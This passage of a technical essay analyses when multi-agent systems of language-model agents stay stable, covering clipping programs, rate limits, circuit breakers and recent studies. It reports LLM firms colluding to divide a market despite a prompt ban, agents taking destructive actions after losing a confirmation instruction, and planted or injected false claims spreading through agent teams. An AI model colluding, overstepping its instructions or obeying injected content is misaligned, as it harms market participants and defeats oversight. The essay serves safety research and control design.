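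The sensitivity of the limit can be much larger than 1, although Binny and Dixit argue that it is at most 1 under mild assumptions. Suppose 4.5% of prediction errors are 1 metre and the rest are 0.1 metres, so the 95% limit is 0.1 metres. If another 1% of errors grow to 1 metre, the distribution of errors moves by 0.009 metres, but the limit rises by 0.9 metres. The sensitivity is then 100, so the strength of the reaction to q would have to be below 0.01 for the product of the two to stay below 1.

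The method was tested in simulation, both with a fixed predictor and with one retrained in every round. "Errors beyond q" is the share of predictions whose error exceeded the limit, q. The target was at most 15% with two vehicles and at most 10% with three. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Vehicles | Method | Collisions | Errors beyond q | Success |
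| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | No limit | 43.0% | n/a | 57.0% |
| 2 | Calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Recalibrated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| 3 | No limit | 35.2% | n/a | 24.5% |
| 3 | Calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Recalibrated | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

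When q was calibrated only once, it was too large with two vehicles, only one of which used a limit, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles that all used limits, it was too small. The improvement in success of up to 9.6% that Binny and Dixit report is relative. The success rate rose from 88.5% to 97.0%, or 8.5 percentage points.

Recalibration alone did not improve success with three vehicles. The loop met its stopping rule after four rounds, but the limits began to change again when Binny and Dixit let it run longer, which suggests that the fixed point was unstable. A small change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence of convergence. The vehicles also have to operate before the limits are right, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. In the best three-vehicle version, 71% of errors exceeded the limit after the first calibration and 27% after the second.

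### Can the sensitivities be measured before deployment?

Mahrous and Di Pietro describe the entries of Γ as measurable in principle but difficult to identify. Each aᵢⱼ is counterfactual, because it describes how agent i's loss would change if agent j deployed something else. Estimates from logs can be wrong, since outside events may affect both agents. If demand rises, for instance, the price goes up and every firm produces more. A firm that compared its rivals' output with the price might conclude that their output raises the price, when it lowers it.

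Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, estimate the sensitivities during deployment. After each round, each agent divides the change in the slope of its loss by the size of the change in everyone's deployments, and keeps the largest ratio so far. All the agents then penalise large decisions enough to raise μ above twice the combined sensitivity. In three simulated games, this method reached a stable equilibrium within about ten rounds.

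The largest observed ratio can be lower than the true maximum. The agents also have to share their estimates, which competitors may refuse to do. Because the method combines the estimates in the same way as the older aggregate measure, it can add a far larger penalty than necessary. In the ring of 25 agents, it would raise μ from 1 to above 5, even though retraining already converges without the increase.

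A penalty generally also moves the equilibrium. If each of the five firms adds a penalty of q² to its loss, the spectral radius falls from 1.25 to 0.83 and retraining converges. But equilibrium output falls from 3.33 to 2.73 units per firm, and the price buyers pay rises from 13.3 to 16.4.

Statistical methods can show how uncertain the retrained models are, but they don't remove the need for a condition on the sensitivities. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) derives the distribution of the estimation error after each round of retraining, including errors carried over from earlier rounds. The result assumes that the older aggregate measure is below 1.

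Small trial deployments avoid some of the problems with logs, because the developer decides what changes and when. But they reveal only the reactions near the conditions tried. In the school example, moving the prediction from 0.3 to 0.5 changes nothing, but moving it from 0.50 to 0.51 changes every student's result. A trial that stayed below the cut-off would miss this jump, which no finite sensitivity can describe.

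The convergence theorem requires only an upper bound on the sensitivities, so a platform may be able to enforce one instead of measuring each entry. If each agent i's sensitivities to all deployments add up to less than μᵢ, the spectral radius is below 1 for any network. A developer can usually work out μᵢ from its own loss function. In the market, the rule would allow three firms, and a fourth could enter only if the firms' costs rose more steeply with output or if output affected the price less.

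## How far language-model agents meet the conditions

A cap on each agent's sensitivities makes one condition of one theorem true. The other bounds have conditions of their own, and nobody trained language models to satisfy them. Most come down to six:

| Condition | What would count as meeting it | Bounds that need it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurable state | A record that predicts what happens next as well as the full history would | Markov games, safety filters |
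| Bounded actions | A limit that holds whatever the model outputs | Invariant sets, online control |
| Limited response to others | An upper limit on how strongly each agent reacts | Small-gain and contraction conditions |
| Fixed policy | The same behaviour after a test as during it | Any bound estimated from tests or logs |
| Separate errors | Joint failures no more common than chance would produce | Mean-field bounds, stochastic stability |
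| Play near equilibrium | A small limit on what any agent could gain by deviating | Price of anarchy, robust equilibria |

### A measurable state

A language model's next action can depend on anything in its context, which may exceed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Experimenters keep the state smaller by limiting what the agent sees. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), models from four providers each set prices for one of four firms. Each model sees the last 20 rounds and two notes it wrote to itself, each at most 40 words long. Anyone who logs all of this has the complete state, so the market fits the definition of a Markov game. There are still far too many states for methods that list every one. If each price can take 100 values, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible 20-round price histories.

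When the state is the content of messages, a second model usually has to score it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared one such judge, a DeepSeek model, with the combined scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Agreement was 0.87 for factual errors but only 0.60 for hallucinations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A bound on the scored error has to allow for that disagreement.

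Agents' joint behaviour is hard to measure across companies because no firm can see the other firms' prompts or messages. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, found no study that records coordination across firms in a live market. Standard measures of herding exist, but none of the reviewed studies applied them to live trading by agents. An exchange could still measure prices and order flow, since it receives every order placed there.

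### Bounded actions

This is the easiest condition to meet, because an ordinary program can reject any order above a given size. An instruction in the prompt doesn't count, since the model may ignore it.

Published designs often have no program outside the language model to enforce limits. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and the code of the seven that had released it. None of the seven enforced a position limit (a cap on holdings) or a stop-loss (a rule that sells once losses reach a set level) outside the language model. All seven also lacked the code that sends orders to a market, so a firm that deployed one would have to write that code and could put the limits there.

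For agents that mainly send messages, capping the size or number of those messages achieves less, because a message's effect depends on how its readers respond, and one sentence can redirect every agent that reads it.

### How strongly agents respond to one another

Yu and colleagues measured these responses in teams of agents that answer questions together:

1. They ran the same task twice, the second time with an error inserted into the input.
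2. A judge model scored how much each agent's input and output had changed, from 0 to 1, for several kinds of error.
3. From these scores, they fitted one matrix for how upstream messages alter an agent's input and another for how the agent's output responds.
4. They multiplied the matrices along the team's workflow to predict the change in the final answer.

This resembles the gain matrices used for networks, but the calculation covers a fixed number of rounds, so the spectral radius doesn't need to be below 1. Across six workflows and three Qwen models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct fit from the inserted error to the final answer.

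The method is much better at ranking teams than at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct fit. The matrices describe typical responses and, as Yu and colleagues make clear, are not certified limits. An agent that ignores nine small errors and doubles the tenth has an average gain of 0.2, but a small-gain theorem would have to use its largest gain, which is 2.

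In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They planted one false statement, an outdated notice about a data source, in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it, including in teams with a reviewer. How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In LangGraph, where a supervisor directs several workers, an error planted with the supervisor reached every agent, while one planted with a worker reached 9.7% of agents.

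Their model of the spread has two rates. An agent that holds the error passes it to each reader with probability β per round, and an agent drops it with probability δ. While few agents hold the error, it spreads if

β × (spectral radius of the network of who reads whom) > δ

For a decentralised team, the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so the error would die out only if the spectral radius were below 0.07. Any such network with a feedback loop has a spectral radius of at least 1, so by this estimate every team with such a loop amplifies the error. But these rates may be unusually high, because the notice was in the agent's instructions, which models generally give more weight than an ordinary message.

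Other teams correct their own mistakes. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes teams of six agents, built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, that discussed 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. The amount of false content fell by 6% in ordinary runs, but grew when the researchers attacked the teams, for instance by injecting false claims. Each error caused an average of 0.86 further errors when the agents formed a ring, 1.13 when every agent read every other agent, and 1.21 when a few agents had most of the links.

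False content in the ring still grew by 18%, even though the value was below 1. That value is an average over agents and excludes new errors that arise during the discussion. As in the cruise-control tests, measurements from ordinary runs would also understate the gain under harsher conditions.

A model's response can even change direction. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped twice in 100 rounds. They measured λ, the number of units a model ordered per dollar of mispricing, which ranged from 1.15 to 1.51 for three Claude and Gemini models. Prices tracked the true value more closely when a model's λ was larger, and replacing random traders with any of the models made prices more accurate.

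Every model then received the same commentary, which claimed the displayed value was 25–30% too high. All their orders had pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was harmless, but only 42% to 68% did so when it was misleading. In a market made up entirely of models, the misleading commentary raised the average pricing error to five to seven times its baseline. A limit based on the earlier λ would have covered the size of the models' response but not the change in its direction.

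The stabilising result also depends on how the simulation moves the price. Each round, the price changes by δ times the average order, where δ here is the price impact. If all traders have the same λ, each round multiplies the mispricing by 1 − δλ, however many traders there are. With λ = 1.51, the mispricing shrinks as long as δ is below 1.32. If the total order moved the price instead, the mispricing with 100 such traders would shrink only if δ were below 0.013. A third copy destabilised the error-correction system for the same reason.

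### Policies that stay fixed

Even if a developer freezes a model's weights, prompt and tools, the agent's behaviour may still change as its context fills up. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models' refusal rates for harmful requests shift by 30–70% once the context passes 100,000 tokens. Agents also summarise old context to save space, and the summary can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The paper reports real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after losing such an instruction.

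Such an agent may still have a fixed policy in the formal sense, and the test may have covered too few of the situations the agent can meet. Li and colleagues also ran twelve models through four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them consistently. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence about behaviour in a different one.

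Changing the population of agents can have the same effect. *Machine Spirits* (2026) describes simulated asset markets in which copies of one frontier model kept prices close to fundamental value. Markets with five copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and one other agent produced bubbles in every run. The largest bubble across the experiments reached 14.9 times the fundamental price. When placed among the five Qwen agents, Gemini-3-Flash switched to a strategy that exploited them and made prices more volatile, while GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously and calmed the market. A developer who had tested Gemini-3-Flash only with copies of itself would not have seen that strategy.

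To meet the condition in practice, a developer would need to rerun tests whenever the model, the memory system or the mix of other agents changes. The developer controls the first two but often won't know when the mix of other agents has changed.

### Errors that copies share

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. If N agents all have pairwise correlation ρ, they are worth about

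N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For ten copies this is 1.4, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. The measured value stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 from 5 agents to 40. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%.

Much of the correlation came from preference optimisation, which trains a model to produce answers people prefer. In one family of 8-billion-parameter models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. In another test, giving the ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Agents built on different small models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them would be equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters.

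Using models from different companies may help even less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some answers may have leaked into the training data, which would affect these correlations. Ross and colleagues studied seven models and found that more capable pairs had more correlated errors, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. In their data, averaging any number of models would leave about half of a single model's variance.

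*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such figures depend on what one would expect from independent models. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of easy questions and 90% of hard ones, and their errors are independent within each group. If half the questions are hard, their errors have a correlation of 0.64 even though the models share no flaw. A bound on joint failure has to cover shared errors whatever their cause, but the cause affects the remedy, because using a different model won't help with questions that are hard for every model.

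Shared inputs can do as much damage as shared training. When Yu and colleagues gave the same factual error to every agent that read the task, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

Agents can make correlated errors without copying one another. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. The same survey also describes a study in which models copied analysts' ratings when the prompt included them. Agents that ignore one another can therefore still all sell because they read the same rating.

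### Play near an equilibrium

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied collusion in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. They could not talk to each other, but each saw the market's history and kept notes. The firms could collude by dividing the market, so that each mostly made one product and faced little competition in it.

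The team used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. It ran 90 markets under each of three regimes: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and enforced rules. It graded each market from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe) by comparing the firms' specialisation and the concentration of production with the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

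| Regime | Average grade | Severe collusion | Specialisation above Nash level | Total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% | 137% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% | 125% | 76,711 |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% | 27% | 66,815 |

The written ban had no reliable effect. With two copies of GPT-5 Mini, the average grade was worse with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model.

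Under the enforced rules, a program without a language model monitored the public quantities for signs such as high concentration or firms moving in step. It issued a warning for a first offence. For repeated offences, it fined the firm 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally suspended it from the market. A firm could earn back its good standing. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

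Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the design with a condition for deterrence. If collusion earns a firm an extra Δπ per round, evidence of it triggers a sanction with probability p, and the sanction costs S, collusion doesn't pay when

pS ≥ Δπ

For example, if collusion earns an extra 200 and the program catches it 40% of the time, the sanction must cost at least 500.

The drop in collusion was large and occurred in all six pairings, but the program penalised the same concentration and specialisation that the grade measures. Firms might have learned to avoid those signs while keeping prices high. Total profit fell by only 16%, and fines may account for some of that, so the gain for buyers is less certain than the improvement in grades.

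The grades also don't show whether play was near an equilibrium of the repeated game. Dividing the market can be an equilibrium if each firm expects the other to retaliate after a deviation. Checking this would require holding one agent's policy fixed, searching for the other's best reply over the whole game, and measuring how much the other agent would gain by switching to it. For a price-of-anarchy bound, low average regret in the market logs would be enough.

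### The model's output as a bounded disturbance

A designer can avoid most of these conditions by not giving the language model direct control. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey by Du and Chan, describes using the model as a supervisor. Every few seconds or minutes, the model chooses settings such as a target, while a conventional controller, already known to be stable, makes the fast corrections.

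The model chooses a setting θ = θ* + e, where θ* is the ideal setting and e is the model's error. If the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in θ, an error of size ε shifts that output by at most Lε. This shift acts like any other disturbance, so if the controller is input-to-state stable, the system's error stays within a limit that grows with ε. Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem because nobody has proven a limit on ε for a language model, which can be confident and badly wrong.

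A simple program can supply the limit by clipping the setting to a fixed range. Suppose the controller moves a shared quantity x halfway to a target r at every step:

x′ = 0.5x + 0.5r + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1

The ideal target is 0, and the program only allows targets between −0.2 and 0.2. As a result, an error that starts small never exceeds (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1)/0.5 = 0.4, even if the model picks the worst allowed target every time. With the ideal target, the limit would be 0.2. If the model is slow or fails to answer, the controller keeps the last target, which is also within this range.

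With several models, the program has to clip their combined effect. If ten agents can each shift the target by 0.2, a shared error can move it by 2, and the limit rises to 2.2. If the program clips the total shift to 0.2 instead, the limit stays at 0.4 for any number of agents, whether or not their errors are correlated.

It also matters which setting the model changes, because a wrong target pushes x by a fixed amount, while a wrong correction strength pushes it by an amount that grows with x. If the model could make the controller remove 2.4 times the error, the error would grow without limit. Restricting the fraction removed to between 0.2 and 1.8 gives a limit of 0.5 in this example. In systems with several variables, switching between settings that are each stable can still make the system unstable. Du and Chan note that few researchers have analysed such switching by language models.

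For more complex systems, the program can be a safety filter that changes each command as little as necessary. In two drone projects that Du and Chan describe, SwarmGPT and SkySim, a language model proposes flight paths and a conventional program corrects them to avoid collisions. Du and Chan consider this the only current approach to coordinating many agents with language models that has a real safety guarantee. Conformal prediction, which lets a planner defer when it is unsure, limits errors only with some probability.

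All of this requires a system that is stable to start with. Drones and power grids meet this condition, but no controller steadily returns a shared codebase to a working state. Automated tests and the ability to undo changes come closest, but they only help with faults that the tests detect.

### Rate limits and staggered timing

Platforms can also make conditions hold for agents that act directly. For example, the three copies that each subtract 0.8x together turn x into −1.4x. If a platform lets each agent change x by at most c per step, the agents keep overshooting, but large errors no longer cause ever larger corrections. If outside disturbances are at most W, and W is at most 3c, an error that starts small never exceeds 1.75c + W, which is 0.275 when c = 0.1 and W = 0.1.

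For N copies, the limit is (N − 1.25)c + W, so a platform that doesn't know how many agents will join should cap their combined rate. But a tight cap can stop agents from doing necessary work. Three agents with c = 0.1 can reduce the error by at most 0.3 per step. If the error grows by 5% per step on its own and disturbances can add as much as 0.1, the agents may never recover from an error above 4.

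Staggered timing is less restrictive. The three copies were safe when they took turns, and random timing gives much of the same benefit without a schedule. If each acts with probability 1/3 at every step, independently of the others, all three act together only 3.7% of the time, and each step multiplies the average squared error by 0.47. This doesn't put a hard limit on the error, since an unlucky run of steps can still make it grow. Random timing also fails if one event prompts all the agents to act at once.

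### Circuit breakers and the flash crash

In the 2010 flash crash, a rate limit failed and a trading pause seems to have worked. According to the joint report by the US securities and futures regulators, one firm was using a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program limited its sales to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. As high-speed traders passed contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. A limit does not bound agents' joint behaviour if it depends on a quantity they can increase.

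The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. But the pause covered only the futures, and many individual stocks kept falling.

Wang and Saxena tested whether today's safeguards would stop a crash caused by language models. They first recorded how three current models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) traded a single position. All three sold everything after one fake headline, and did the same when given the fake press release that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes in 2000.

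In a simulated market with 400 agents that made the same decisions as these models, the headline caused a crash in every run because all the agents sent their sell orders within one decision cycle. In runs without fake news, 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened a crash like that of 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. The trading pause that US exchanges now apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with the headline. Two other controls removed both effects: an automatic freeze on orders that does not wait for a language model, and hard loss limits outside the model. None of the 15 published designs describes such a freeze.

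How well these controls work depends on their details. *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that if many similar agents reach their stop-loss levels together, their sales can add to volatility. A limit that blocks orders doesn't have this problem. A pause at a known threshold can also encourage traders to sell before it starts. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after it closed the market early twice. If the agents are keeping a system under control, as in the earlier example of fallbacks, stopping them all may cause it to fail.

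### Are small models relevant?

In the experiments above, models reversed their trades after reading misleading commentary, changed strategy among weaker traders, and behaved differently with a long context. A game with two actions and no text would not have revealed these behaviours, which supports the limits that the Schmidt Sciences funding call places on toy games.

Control theorists can reply that a bound requires only an outer limit on what the agent can do, not a realistic model of it. In the target-setting example, the limit of 0.4 holds whether the agent is a language model, a random number generator or a hostile competitor. A more realistic model might justify a tighter limit, but the 0.4 limit could be false only if an agent got around the clipping program or the equation for x were wrong.

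The reply is convincing where a program stands between the agents and the thing they can damage. It is weaker where the only available outer limit is too wide to give a useful bound, or where the harm lies in the meaning of a message. The funders don't reject the underlying ideas, since in the same call they invite work on circuit breakers, desynchronisation and limits on how fast agents act, but they exclude solutions in which one overseer controls all the agents. An exchange that limits orders controls access to a market without controlling the agents, but there may be no equivalent for agents that meet on the open internet.

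Wang and Saxena's experiment is one compromise between the two positions. They measured how real models decide, simulated a population too large to run directly, and then tested limits that don't depend on the model. This approach doesn't capture how agents in a real market would adapt to one another and to the limits. Running a smaller population of live agents under the same limits would help reveal ways around them.
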